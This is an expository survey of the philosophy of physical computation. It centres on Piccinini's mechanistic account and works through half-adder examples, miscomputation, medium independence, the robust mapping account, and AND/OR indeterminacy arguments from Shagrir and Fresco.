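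| Input wire 1 | Input wire 2 | Output of gate B | Output of gate D |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low |
| low | high | low | high |
| high | low | low | high |
| high | high | high | low |

Suppose 7 volts arrive on wire 1 and 2 volts on wire 2. The first input is high and the second low, so gate B puts out a low voltage and gate D a high one. With inputs of 9 and 4 volts, the exact outputs might differ slightly, but their classes would be the same. The table therefore describes every run of the circuit, including those that never take place.

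This is a complete computational description by Piccinini's standards. It names the parts, their functions and their organization, and it gives a rule that covers all the inputs. It explains why the circuit responds as it does and what would happen if someone cut a branch or swapped the gates. It also applies to other media. *Pondering computation in the real world*, a forum post, describes both a half-adder with toggle switches and colored lights and a machine that adds with marbles. Any marble device whose parts had these functions, with the presence or absence of a marble in place of high and low, would perform the same computation as the circuit.

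### What the word "adder" adds

We turn the circuit into an adder by letting low stand for 0 and high for 1, and reading the two outputs as a binary numeral with B's digit on the left. Every row of the table is then a correct sum. Two lows give 00, a low and a high give 01, and two highs give 10, the binary numeral for two.

Calling the circuit an adder tells us what someone might use it for and why anyone would put these two gates together. It also groups the circuit with other devices, such as a mechanical calculator that works in decimal digits, though the calculator's table looks quite different. Commenting on a blog post about his work in *Computation without Representation*, Piccinini points out that addition of numerals, unlike addition of numbers, is a different function in binary, decimal and Roman notation, because the input and output strings are different. He accepts both ways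 of grouping functions, but holds that computations are distinguished by their strings.

Some of what calling the circuit an "adder" seems to contribute is already present in the wiring. Nothing inside the two gates puts B's output to the left of D's, but the wiring does so in a larger circuit that adds two strings of four digits. This circuit adds the last pair of digits, passes any carry to the pair before it, and so on. The output of the first stage's gate B runs to the next stage, while the output of gate D goes straight to the result. If the carry arrives too late, it will not affect the result. So even "carry" has a counterpart that we can describe by voltages and timing.

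The strings stand for numbers, but this is not part of the wiring. It matters to someone doing accounts but, as with the pocket calculator, makes no difference to how the gates behave. Piccinini also regards a change of labels, such as calling the high voltage 0 and the low one 1, as a change of notation that leaves the computation unchanged. Critics dispute this because the change turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

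### Faulty gates and miscomputation

Suppose now that gate B breaks and always puts out a low voltage. Gate D still works.

| Inputs | B and D, as the rule requires | B and D, with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | low, low |
| low, high | low, high | low, high |
| high, low | low, high | low, high |
| high, high | high, low | low, low |

In Piccinini's definition, a mechanism miscomputes when it is computing a mathematical function *f* on an input *i* and outputs something other than *f(i)*. The circuit's fault is always present, but it causes a miscomputation only when both input voltages are high.

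A theory that identifies a computation with a causal pattern has difficulty with this case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the right-hand column also describes a mathematical function, *g*, and the broken circuit realizes the causal pattern for *g*. On such a theory, the circuit has stopped computing *f* and now computes *g* without error. On the mechanistic account, gate B still has the function it had before it broke, so the circuit should compute *f* and fails to. The argument works only if a broken part keeps its function, a common assumption in medicine and engineering. For example, a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

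An artifact's function, which sets the standard for correct computation, seems to depend partly on people outside the artifact. *Miscomputing Individualistically* instead combines the mechanistic account with the view that a system's computations do not depend on its surroundings, and argues that this version explains miscomputation easily while its rivals have trouble. It is less clear how this would work for a calculator if its function depends on its users' goals.

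Piccinini also counts other failures as miscomputation. A part that doesn't compute, such as a battery, may fail, or a designer may choose a clock that runs too fast for the circuit. Programmers make errors, results lose accuracy through rounding, and computers run out of memory. The broken gate fails by a standard that comes from the mechanism. But if a programmer writes "subtract" instead of "add", every gate may work correctly, and the machine fails only by the standard of what the programmer wanted. It is harder to say what the standard is for a trained neural network, whose weights nobody chose one by one.

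Miscomputing is also different from misrepresenting. A machine that sorts meaningless strings can put them in the wrong order even though it represents nothing, and a painting can misrepresent its subject without computing anything.

### Why rocks and stomachs do not compute

The warming rock has no teleological function, so nothing would have gone wrong if its temperature had fallen instead of going from T to T+1. The same is true of planetary systems and the weather. Piccinini adds that these systems do not take in inputs, process them and produce outputs. The starting positions of the planets do not enter the system, stay in it for a while and leave, even if one calls them "inputs".

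The stomach has a function, inputs and outputs, but Piccinini argued in 2007 that it does not compute, because it does not process strings of digits. Bites of food don't work as digits because they come in endlessly many sizes and compositions, and digestion does not sort them into a small number of types. Digestion depends instead on whether their molecules are carbohydrates, fats or proteins. The order of the bites also makes little difference, since chewing and digestive fluids soon turn them into a fairly uniform mass. Piccinini considered this strong evidence but not proof, because he thinks the science of digestion has to settle the question.

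This argument was no longer enough once he allowed computations on vehicles other than strings. In the 2015 book, medium independence excludes the stomach, since digestion must break down particular chemicals. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, written by a defender of the semantic view, medium independence also excludes cooking and cleaning, and the requirement of a rule excludes random-number generators, which output digits that no rule determines. The review also remarks that being a mechanism does not by itself distinguish computers, because stomachs are mechanisms too.

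Running a program is not enough for computing either. Some automatic looms follow a program, but they perform the same operations whatever thread is in them, so their output does not depend on the input in the way a computational rule requires.

The account may still classify some systems in unexpected ways. *Biological computation*, using a close variant of Piccinini's definition, considers the heart as a biological computer and allows that one model of an organ may count as a computer while another does not. If the heart does compute, pumping is not the computation, because pumping has to move a liquid. Piccinini has said that whether bacteria compute is an empirical question. He also accepts that a great many things count as logic gates, since anything with two kinds of input and an output logically related to them qualifies. To form a larger computing system, though, gates must put out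 the same kind of signal that they take in, and they need a power supply, the right wiring and a common rhythm. Few things in nature meet these conditions, so this concession does little harm to his account.

### From digits to other vehicles

The account has changed a good deal since its early versions. The unpublished paper *Computation Without Representation* (Piccinini 2004) already held that functional properties, not content, determine which computational state a state is. The published paper of the same title (Piccinini 2008) says that mechanistic explanations specify those properties. At that stage, computing meant processing strings of digits, and *Computing Mechanisms* excluded analog computers, which work on continuously varying quantities and used to be called differential analyzers. Piccinini suggested that they got the name "computer" largely because they competed with digital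 computers for the same customers.

Neural networks were an awkward case because many of them have units whose activity varies continuously. In 2007 Piccinini counted most of them as digital, arguing that theorists read the activity of the input and output units only when it is close to certain standard values. This argument covers a network that answers yes or no, but not one whose output can be any number within a range.

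The generic definition makes such arguments unnecessary because it requires medium-independent vehicles but does not require them to be digits. Analog computers now count as computing systems, and so do all neural networks, including those that are not digital. The kinds of computation differ in their vehicles.

| Kind of computation | Vehicles | What the processing depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Strings of digits | The types of the digits and their order |
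| Analog | Continuous variables | Their values, as far as the system can distinguish them |
| Quantum | Qubits | Quantum states, not always clearly distinguishable from one another |
| Neural | Trains of spikes | Mainly how often and when the spikes occur |

An analog computer can distinguish the values of a continuous variable only to within some margin of error. A system must be able to distinguish types of digits unambiguously, so continuous variables are not digits. Continuous variables are still medium-independent, since only the differences between their values matter, whether the variable is a voltage or the rotation of a shaft.

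The 2007 definition used the exact mathematical notion of a rule on strings. The generic definition is wider but less specific about what a rule is, so it depends more on medium independence to exclude processes that only look like computing.

### Neural computation and neural representation

Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either occur or do not. This all-or-none character led Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to propose in 1943 that the brain performs digital computations. Others soon suggested that the brain was an analog computer instead.

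Piccinini thinks both sides were wrong. He developed his argument with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, and it became a central part of his book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020). *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* gives a short version. The frequency or exact timing of spikes matters in neural signals, whereas only the types of the digits and their order matter in digital signals. But neural signals are not continuous variables either, because they consist mostly of separate, all-or-none spikes. He concludes that neural computation is a kind of its own, though he allows that some neural processes may be digital or close to it.

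If he is right, the mathematics of Turing machines is not the right tool for describing most of what the brain does, and neural computation needs a mathematical theory of its own. Psychologists could also attribute to the mind only computations that spiking neurons can perform. It is unclear how much this would constrain them, since one kind of system can often approximate the results of another.

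Piccinini also holds that the brain has structural representations, which are systems of internal states that vary with things outside them, are causally connected to those things, can occur when those things are absent, and can guide behavior. He argues that neuroscientists no longer need to infer that such states exist, because they can now observe and manipulate them in the laboratory. He therefore agrees with the semantic view that cognition involves computing on representations.

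He disagrees with it about why the brain counts as computing. He holds that neural processes are computations because their function is to transform spike trains according to rules that depend on spike rate and timing, which are medium-independent. The spike trains also represent things, such as a face or a limb's position, but this isn't what makes the processes computations.

In the brain, however, computing and representing are closely connected. *Situated Neural Representations* explains why nervous systems have medium-independent vehicles. An animal has to turn light, sound and signals from its own body into internal states that it can combine and use to control what it does. Since the states must serve all these purposes, they are defined by their function rather than their physical makeup. So one important reason brains compute is that they need to encode information about their surroundings.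 Encoding is still not part of what computing is, but the two are hard to separate in a real case. Neurons in a dish may represent nothing, but they also no longer contribute to an animal's goals, so on the 2015 account of function it is doubtful that they still compute.

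## Objections to the account and its later revision

Piccinini's definition uses medium independence to exclude stomachs from the class of computing systems and teleological functions to exclude planets. Critics have argued that neither notion can do this. Piccinini has answered many of them, and in 2024 he and the engineer Neal Anderson published a theory of implementation whose conditions include neither notion.

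### Maley's dilemma

Maley argues that the medium independence requirement excludes either too few systems or every natural system, including the brain. The result depends on how we establish that a system's rule is medium-independent.

With a natural system, we have to start from its behavior. Scientists find out which inputs lead to which outputs and which physical properties of the inputs make a difference. If only a few properties do, the rule relating inputs to outputs counts as medium-independent. Neurons meet this condition, because the equations for how they fire include voltage but not color or weight. Piccinini and Bahar had offered two other reasons for counting neural signals as medium-independent: spike trains look much the same whether light, sound or touch sets them off, and a silicon circuit could produce them too. Maley finds both irrelevant, because the first concerns what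 causes the spikes and the second shows only that different materials can do the same job, which is also true of corkscrews.

The problem is that many other things also pass the test. A cylinder lock turns only when a key lifts each of its pins to the right height. Its input is a series of heights, and its output is turning or staying put. The key's color and temperature don't matter, nor does its material, as long as it is rigid. Responding to heights this way is also the lock's function, so by this test the lock computes. Similar reasoning applies to lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. Piccinini and Bahar had said that the governor does not compute.

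Suppose instead that we start, as computer scientists do, with a rule whose definition mentions no physical property. Any device that people build to follow the rule then has a medium-independent rule by definition. This correctly counts laptops as computing and excludes locks. But nobody has defined a rule for neurons to follow. Scientists could stipulate a medium-independent one, but then the stipulation would settle whether the brain computes, which the mechanistic account was supposed to do.

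Some people would accept an account of computation that excludes the brain. According to *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a blog post about the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), computational models of the brain are legitimate science, but it is problematic to claim that neural systems literally compute. Piccinini can't accept this exclusion, since neural computation is one of the main things he wants to explain.

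Maley considers ways to exclude locks and sprinklers while keeping neurons. Requiring digital vehicles would exclude analog computers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a system represent its rules would exclude neurons.

A better reply uses Piccinini's contrast between sorting a list and catching mice. Locks and sprinklers ignore most properties of their inputs, but like mousetraps, they have to produce a specific physical effect. A lock has to hold a door shut, and a sprinkler has to move water. An electronic lock has a chip that compares the code with a stored one and a bolt that holds the door, and only the chip computes.

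Maley's differential gear is a harder case. In a car, it lets the left and right wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. Engineers used the same kind of gear to do arithmetic in mechanical analog computers. Maley concludes that only representation distinguishes the two, because in the computer the gear's rotation stands for the value of a variable. But the gears also have different functions, since the car needs its wheels to rotate, while the computer needs only a quantity that varies in the right way, which could be a voltage if the rest of the machine worked on voltages. The mechanistic account can therefore distinguish the gears without appealing to content, provided that a part's function can depend on the system around it. This reply makes the account rely heavily on teleological functions.

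Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, argues that neural signaling depends on its medium because brains have to be efficient. A system saves energy by exploiting the properties its material has at a particular scale. A digital computer leaves most of its physical properties unused and is less efficient as a result. Anderson and Piccinini answer that *every* implementation depends on its medium, including a laptop's, and that the same computation can still be possible in another medium. This is correct, but it leaves open which properties of neural signals matter to the rest of the brain. If spike rate and timing are nearly all that matters, other media could do the same job. Few could if dozens of chemical details matter too, and "medium-independent" would then mean little when applied to the brain.

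### Is a computational explanation mechanistic?

Haimovici argued in 2013 that the mechanistic account also faces a dilemma about explanation. Mechanistic explanations are supposed to describe the physical parts of a system in some detail, while computational explanations leave out nearly all such detail. An explanation without the detail is incomplete as a mechanistic one, but an explanation that includes it fits only one kind of hardware, so medium independence is lost.

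Piccinini replied in 2015 that a mechanistic explanation needs only the relevant details at the relevant level. A biologist can explain circulation without describing atoms. In computing, the relevant physical details are the degrees of freedom, the ways the parts can vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that an abstract description of a computer still describes a concrete thing and merely omits some facts about it.

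Coelho Mollo thinks this reply makes the word "mechanistic" apply too widely. Saying that a laptop has a processor implies that some physical arrangement in it can do what processors do. Nearly all explanations place weak constraints of this kind on the things they explain, so if such constraints were enough, nearly all explanations would be mechanistic.

Coelho Mollo's own solution is to separate the question of which computation a system performs from the question of how it performs it. We answer the first by describing the system's functional organization, without saying what it is made of, and the second by describing its physical parts. A computer with vacuum tubes and one with transistors can both add, but the explanation of how they do it differs. In the half-adder, we can identify the computation from the table of high and low voltages, but we need to describe the transistors to explain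 why gate B's output goes high when both inputs are high. Mechanisms still matter on this version, because he also holds that physical computing systems are mechanisms with that teleological function.

The proposal means giving up the claim that the computational description is itself a mechanistic explanation. Some philosophers have tried to save the claim:

- Zoe Drayson, who defends medium independence, asked Piccinini in 2024 how a vehicle can be medium-independent and also part of a concrete mechanism. He answered that a medium-independent vehicle is an *aspect* of a concrete state, one that different implementations share. In the half-adder, a wire's being high is an aspect of its being at 7 volts, and it can have effects.
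- Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, notes that we usually count two mechanisms as the same type if the same concrete components do the same things in the same arrangement. He argues that computing systems are mechanisms of a higher order, which we should divide into generalized components such as logic gates.
- Luke Kersten suggested, also in 2024, that computational descriptions idealize as well as omit. We describe a memory cell as having exactly two states, for example, although its voltage passes through others on the way.

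These proposals differ from Coelho Mollo's mainly over whether a pattern of gates, described without reference to any material, should be called a mechanism. It is unclear what evidence could settle this, and the non-semantic description of the half-adder is the same either way.

### What gives a part its function

Maley notes that a heart is for pumping, but the pigment that helps make some eyes green isn't *for* making them green. Philosophers disagree about where this difference comes from.

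Piccinini holds that a mechanism's function comes from the stable contribution its type makes to the goals of organisms. A broken gate therefore still has the function that other gates of its type perform, even though it contributes nothing itself.

The main rival theory of function, developed by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, explains a thing's function by its history. On this theory, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. An artifact's function similarly comes from the history of its design or copying. The two theories usually agree about hearts and calculators, but they can disagree about a useful new mutation, since natural selection has not yet acted on it.

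Neither theory fits the idea that computing depends only on what happens inside a system. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard happened to assemble an exact duplicate of the half-adder. On both theories the duplicate would have no function, and so wouldn't compute, because nobody designed it, nothing selected it, and nobody uses it. Yet it would respond to every pair of voltages as the ordinary half-adder does. If someone then used it to add, it would begin to compute on Piccinini's theory, although nothing inside it had changed. Piccinini criticized the semantic view for making a laptop's status as a computer depend on an observer's interpretation, and his own view raises a similar worry by making that status depend on people's goals.

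Dewhurst responded in 2018 with a version of the mechanistic account that does without teleological functions. He adopts Carl Craver's view that a part's function is the role it plays in whatever a scientist wants to explain. Whether something computes then depends on the explanatory perspective, though its physical structure still limits which computations we can attribute to it. This version avoids a controversial theory of biological purpose, but it weakens the account of miscomputation, because gate B would be faulty only from the perspective of someone who takes it to be part of a working half-adder. Coelho Mollo argues against such views in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*. Part of the background is that philosophers want an objective notion of computation because the computational theory of cognition, on which much of cognitive science rests, needs one.

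The two main parts of Piccinini's definition may also conflict. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute*, points out that computation is medium-independent, whereas teleology is sensitive to what vehicles are made of. A spike helps an animal by releasing particular chemicals onto particular cells, so neurons seem to have the function of passing on *spikes*, not of manipulating any vehicle with the same degrees of freedom. Coelho Mollo thinks the tension goes away once we consider what gives computing systems their functions. One way to ease it is to note that an animal must combine signals from light, sound and its own body. The animal then benefits from the pattern these signals share, which is medium-independent even if the chemicals are not.

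### The robust mapping account

Anderson and Piccinini return to the idea that a system computes if its physical states map onto the states of a computation. In Anderson and Piccinini (2017), in *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, they had already ranked computational descriptions by how much they demand of a physical system. Their 2024 book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*, gives three conditions for a genuine implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes:

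- For each value of each variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto it.
- When one physical state leads to another, the computational states they map onto must follow each other in the same way.
- Each physical state must be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto.

They call the last condition physical-computational equivalence. Consider a NOT gate whose output becomes its next input. Suppose the gate treats voltages below 5 volts as low, which we map to 0, and voltages above 5 volts as high, which we map to 1. If we know only that the gate is at 0, we can predict that it will go to 1, then 0, then 1. Knowing that the voltage is 1.2 volts rather than 1.9 doesn't let us predict anything more, because the gate responds to both voltages in the same way. So the gate meets the condition, but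 the warming rock does not, because we can also tell from its exact temperature how many steps it has already taken.

The second condition is needed too. Suppose we put the boundary between 0 and 1 at 3 volts, although a NOT gate switches at 5. An input of 4 volts would then count as 1, but the gate would output a high voltage because 4 is below its switching point. That output would also count as 1, when it should be 0.

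According to Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, physical-computational equivalence filters out the arbitrary groupings of states on which arguments for universal computation depend. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, describes how they apply it to an argument about finite-state automata based on Chalmers's work. They find that the construction in this argument meets the first two conditions for equivalence but fails the third. A clock of the sort Chalmers added to a rock would fail because its reading shows how far the run has gone.

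The condition may be too demanding if read strictly. If a NOT gate's battery is running down, each high voltage may be slightly lower than the one before, so one could infer the number of steps from the exact voltage, as from the rock's temperature. Presumably some drift is acceptable in a working computer, but then the account needs a principled limit on how much.

The book also grades descriptions by strength, with usability as a further criterion.

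| Strength of description | States and transitions match | Physical-computational equivalence | Usable by an agent | Where Kersten says the authors place it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | No | No | Traditional mapping and semantic accounts |
| Robust | Yes | Yes | No | The mechanistic account |
| Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Electronic digital computers |

A system is usable in this sense if some plan would let agents choose inputs and reliably get the results, with the system doing all the computing. This rules out cases where the person who encodes the inputs or reads the outputs does part of the computing. Usability is not necessary for computing, because a computer too big for anyone to operate could still be a robust implementation.

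In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel compares computing with counting. We can count a pack of cards as one pack or as fifty-two cards, and we choose the count that suits our purpose without needing a general criterion for which is legitimate. He suggests treating robust mappings the same way, as one useful way of regarding systems among others. Anderson and Piccinini can fairly answer that our purposes don't determine whether a gate's exact voltage gives us more information than its label. But they need a further argument to show that a mapping that fails this test isn't a computation at all, and Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need to draw such a line.

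### Replacing or supplementing the mechanistic account

Some readers of the book questioned what role mechanisms still had. Kersten asks whether the mechanistic account is now obsolete. Miłkowski, in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*, finds it unclear why Anderson and Piccinini still need it, although he has long defended a version of it. Anderson and Piccinini reply that the new requirements "can be incorporated within mechanistic accounts of computation". They regard one requirement, that each value of each variable has its own physical states, as already essentially mechanistic. *Computation and the Mind*, a chapter of the same book, brings back mechanisms, medium independence and teleological functions to argue that cognition is largely computation.

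The robust mapping account is therefore intended to supplement the mechanistic account. It gives conditions under which a system's physical states implement a given computation, whether or not the system has a function. The mechanistic account adds that the system has the function of performing that computation, which provides a standard for miscomputation. The scrapyard half-adder can meet the conditions for robust implementation as soon as the storm assembles it, but if gate B later fails, it has not miscomputed, because it never had a function.

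The supplement also helps with part of Maley's dilemma. He objected that the mechanistic account had no mapping from abstractly defined rules to physical ones, and so gave no way to show that a natural system follows a medium-independent rule. The robust mapping account provides one. The definition of a computation can be medium-independent, and scientists can test whether a brain meets the conditions for implementing it. But the lock is still a problem, because keys cut to within its tolerance all work alike. Only the class each key's height falls into matters, so the lock seems to implement a small computation. To deny that it is a computing system, Piccinini still has to appeal to what the lock is for.

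None of the three conditions mentions content, but defenders of the semantic view can use them too. Anderson and Piccinini offer the account to help improve semantic theories as well as mechanistic ones. Shagrir distinguishes implementing an automaton from computing, so he could accept robust mapping as a theory of implementation and still deny that the scrapyard half-adder computes anything until its voltages represent something.

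## The argument that one gate computes two functions

Suppose a gate meets Anderson and Piccinini's three conditions when we map its low voltages to 0 and its high voltages to 1. It also meets them if we swap the labels, because the exact voltage still adds no information beyond the label. But the gate may then implement a different mathematical function. Shagrir's main argument for the semantic view starts from cases like this and concludes that content helps determine which function the gate computes.

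### AND and OR in the same gate

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate, G, with two input wires and one output wire. The voltage on each wire is always either between 0.2 and 0.7 volts or between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is in the upper range only when both inputs are.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Upper range is 1, lower is 0 | Upper range is 0, lower is 1 |
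|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0.2–0.7 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 0.2–0.7 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 1.0–1.5 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 1.0–1.5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, and the fifth is the truth table for OR, with the rows in a different order. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave a very similar example around 1950.

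We can choose the labels, but a list of which voltages go in and which come out is a hypothesis about the gate that measurements could refute. Fresco and colleagues call this list the grounding function. A labeling replaces the voltages with symbols, and it must use the same symbol for the same range on every wire. If two labelings with the same symbols produce different mathematical functions, it is indeterminate which function the system computes. This claim is much weaker than Putnam's claim about the rock. Both labelings of G use the ranges to which the gate responds, and both hold for every combination of inputs.

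A general rule gives the effect of exchanging the labels. Let f(x, y) be the mathematical function that a gate computes under the old labels. If the inputs have the new labels x and y, their old labels were NOT x and NOT y. The output's old label is therefore f(NOT x, NOT y), and its new label is the opposite. So under the new labels the gate computes

NOT f(NOT x, NOT y),

which logicians call the dual of f. If f is AND, the formula gives 0 only when x and y are both 0, so the dual of AND is OR. The dual of XOR is the function that gives 1 when both inputs are the same. Some functions are their own duals. A NOT gate, for example, is a NOT gate under either labeling.

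Exchanging the labels also changes what the half-adder computes. Gate B changes from AND to OR, and gate D gives 1 when its inputs are the same instead of when they differ. If we still read B's digit on the left, 0 and 0 now give 01, 0 and 1 give 10, and 1 and 1 give 11, so each result is one more than the sum of the inputs. A full adder also takes in a carry, so it adds three digits. Its sum digit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its carry digit is 1 when at least two are. Both functions are self-dual, so a full adder adds correctly whichever range we call 1.

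### Larger networks

Fresco and colleagues argue that, in one sense, the indeterminacy becomes more common in larger circuits, even though many gates constrain one another there. They consider Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 leaves such a function unchanged only if it is self-dual. The table of a function with n inputs has 2^n rows, and each row can end in 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. In a self-dual function, the output for one row fixes the output for the row in which every input is reversed. We can therefore choose freely for only half of the rows, which gives 2^(2^(n−1)) self-dual functions. If all functions are equally likely, the chance of picking a self-dual one is 1 in 4 for two inputs, 1 in 16 for three, and 1 in 65,536 for five.

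Circuits are harder to count, because many circuits compute the same function. Fresco and colleagues therefore use a restricted collection in which each function has exactly one circuit, and each circuit computes only a function, its logical equivalents and their duals. Of the sixteen functions with two inputs, four are self-dual, and the other twelve form six pairs, each sharing a circuit. The collection thus contains ten circuits, six of which are indeterminate. With three inputs, 120 of the 136 circuits are indeterminate, or about 88 percent, and with five inputs more than 99.99 percent are.

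These figures apply to functions and circuits picked at random, but neither engineers nor evolution picks them that way. A useful function can be one of the rare exceptions, as the full adder shows. So the theorems do not establish whether any particular circuit in a computer or a brain is indeterminate. They do show that having many inputs does not remove the problem, and Fresco and colleagues claim only that the theorems shift the burden of proof.

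A related theorem is that a circuit made entirely of self-dual components is itself self-dual. The converse is false, since a full adder is self-dual but can be built from AND, OR and XOR gates, none of which is. So knowing that some of a network's gates are indeterminate isn't enough to tell whether the network is.

### Three voltage ranges

G has only two ranges, and we merely choose which one to call 1. Shagrir describes a device, P, with three ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise.

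| | Input 2 low | Input 2 medium | Input 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 low** | low | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 medium** | medium | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 high** | medium | medium | high |

To read P as a gate with two values, we have to group the medium range with either low or high. If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so P implements AND. If we count low as 0 and both medium and high as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so P implements OR.

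The two functions need not be duals. Shagrir's device Q gives a high output when exactly one input is high, a low output when both inputs are low, and a medium output otherwise. It implements XOR if medium counts as 0 and OR if medium counts as 1. If we connect P and Q to the same two inputs, we get a half-adder when medium counts as 0 and a pair of OR gates when it counts as 1. A third device, R, implements AND under both groupings, but when both of its inputs are medium, it takes 0 and 0 to 0 under the first grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 under the second.

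Shagrir concedes that such devices might be costly and inefficient. But he argues that, for any given automaton, we could use them to build a system that implements both it and a different automaton with as many gates and as much memory. In response to the worry that the alternative readings might be equivalent in a large system, he cites the work of Fresco and colleagues. But their theorems concern functions with many inputs, not networks with many gates, and they cover exchanging labels, not regrouping ranges, so they do not directly address the worry about networks of devices such as P and Q.

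### Indeterminacy of grouping and of interpretation

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that P and G illustrate different kinds of indeterminacy. P illustrates what they call functional indeterminacy, where we have to decide which physical states count as the same abstract state. G illustrates what they call interpretative indeterminacy, where the grouping of physical states is already fixed and we have to decide what each group stands for. We will call these indeterminacy of grouping and indeterminacy of interpretation.

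Interpretation can also be indeterminate when a system works with continuous quantities. Suppose a device outputs the sum of its inputs, so that 1 and 2 give 3. If each value x stands for 2 raised to the power x, the same inputs stand for 2 and 4, and the output stands for 8. Under this interpretation, the device multiplies its inputs. Slide rules work this way. They add lengths, but their scales are logarithmic, so the user reads off a product.

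Fresco and colleagues find a similar case in a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. One zone of the neuron combines a signal about the object's speed with one about its apparent size. On its own, the zone can be described as adding its inputs or as multiplying the quantities whose logarithms it receives. Experiments by Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues suggest that earlier parts of the neuron compress the signals roughly logarithmically and that a later part reverses the compression. The neuron as a whole therefore multiplies, although the zone itself does the same thing under both descriptions.

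A system can have one kind of indeterminacy without the other. An ordinary two-range AND gate is indeterminate only in interpretation. A device that outputs the middle one of three input voltages, each of which may be low, medium or high, would be indeterminate only in how the voltages are grouped. We can group the medium range with the low or the high range, and in both cases the device outputs the value that most of its inputs have. This function is self-dual, so exchanging the labels does not change it.

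If exchanging 0 and 1 is only a change of notation, as Piccinini holds, G poses no problem for his mechanistic account. But regrouping P's voltages changes which physical differences count as differences between vehicles. Fresco and colleagues describe both kinds of case as different labelings of one grounding function and leave open whether the two kinds differ in any deep way.

### The master argument

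Shagrir's argument is about which computation a system performs, not about whether it computes at all. He calls it the master argument. In slightly simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify the system by its computation, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
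4. What determines it is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.
5. So classifying a system by its computation takes content into account.

P and Q establish premise 1. On Shagrir's view, P implements both AND and OR whether or not its voltages mean anything, because computing a function requires content but implementing one does not.

Shagrir supports premise 2 with the machine made from P and Q. Suppose one person adds digits with this machine and another with an ordinary half-adder. We would say that both devices perform the same computation, although only the first also implements a pair of OR gates. If the owner of the first machine later used it for a task that depends on the OR gates, we would no longer classify the two together. This plausibly describes how we talk about devices and their uses. But some defenders of the mechanistic account deny that the computation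 itself changes, because they identify it with the three-range pattern in the table for P, which is the same in both uses.

If we accept premises 1 and 2, premise 3 is hard to avoid. Shagrir contrasts computation with temperature. If a piece of wood and a piece of metal have the same temperature, we need no further fact to classify them together. But the machine made from P and Q implements both automata all the time, so implementing the half-adder can't explain why we count that automaton as its computation in one context and not in another. Its voltages are compatible with both automata, so they can't explain this either, and something outside the machine must make the difference.

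"Indeterminacy" can mean that nothing inside a system settles which function it computes, or that nothing settles it at all. Shagrir's master argument needs only the first, weaker claim, because on his view content settles which function is computed. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, which Cambridge University Press announced for July 2026, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use the word for cases in which there is no fact of the matter about which function the system computes. They devote two chapters to what they call "indeterminacy deniers", who include defenders of robust implementation.

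### The arm and the step to content

Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, uses the example of an arm to show how a gate's surroundings can matter. Gate S gives a low output when both inputs are low, and a high output otherwise. Its inputs come from pressure sensors on the left and right sides of the arm's grasping surface, and its output affects how the arm moves. A high input stands for pressure in one wiring, and a low input does in the other.

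| Input 1 (left) | Input 2 (right) | Output of S | If high stands for pressure | If low stands for pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | no pressure | pressure on both sides |
| low | high | high | right side only | left side only |
| high | low | high | left side only | right side only |
| high | high | high | pressure on both sides | no pressure |

When high stands for pressure, a high output means pressure on at least one side, and Shagrir says we would explain the arm's movement by saying that S computes OR. When low stands for pressure, a low output means pressure on both sides, and we would explain the movement by saying that S computes AND. The gate is physically the same in both wirings, so the difference in which function it computes must come from outside it.

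The example supports premise 3, but it does not show that content makes the difference. The two wirings also differ in which voltage the sensors send when pressed, a causal fact we can state without saying what the voltages represent. Only premise 4 supports the move from "something external decides" to "content decides". Shagrir calls content the straightforward answer, but he acknowledges that others appeal to causal relations with nearby inputs and outputs, to the wider environment or to the purposes of an explanation. The locust neuron also shows that the deciding facts can be close by, since the parts on either side of the adding zone make multiplication the relevant description.

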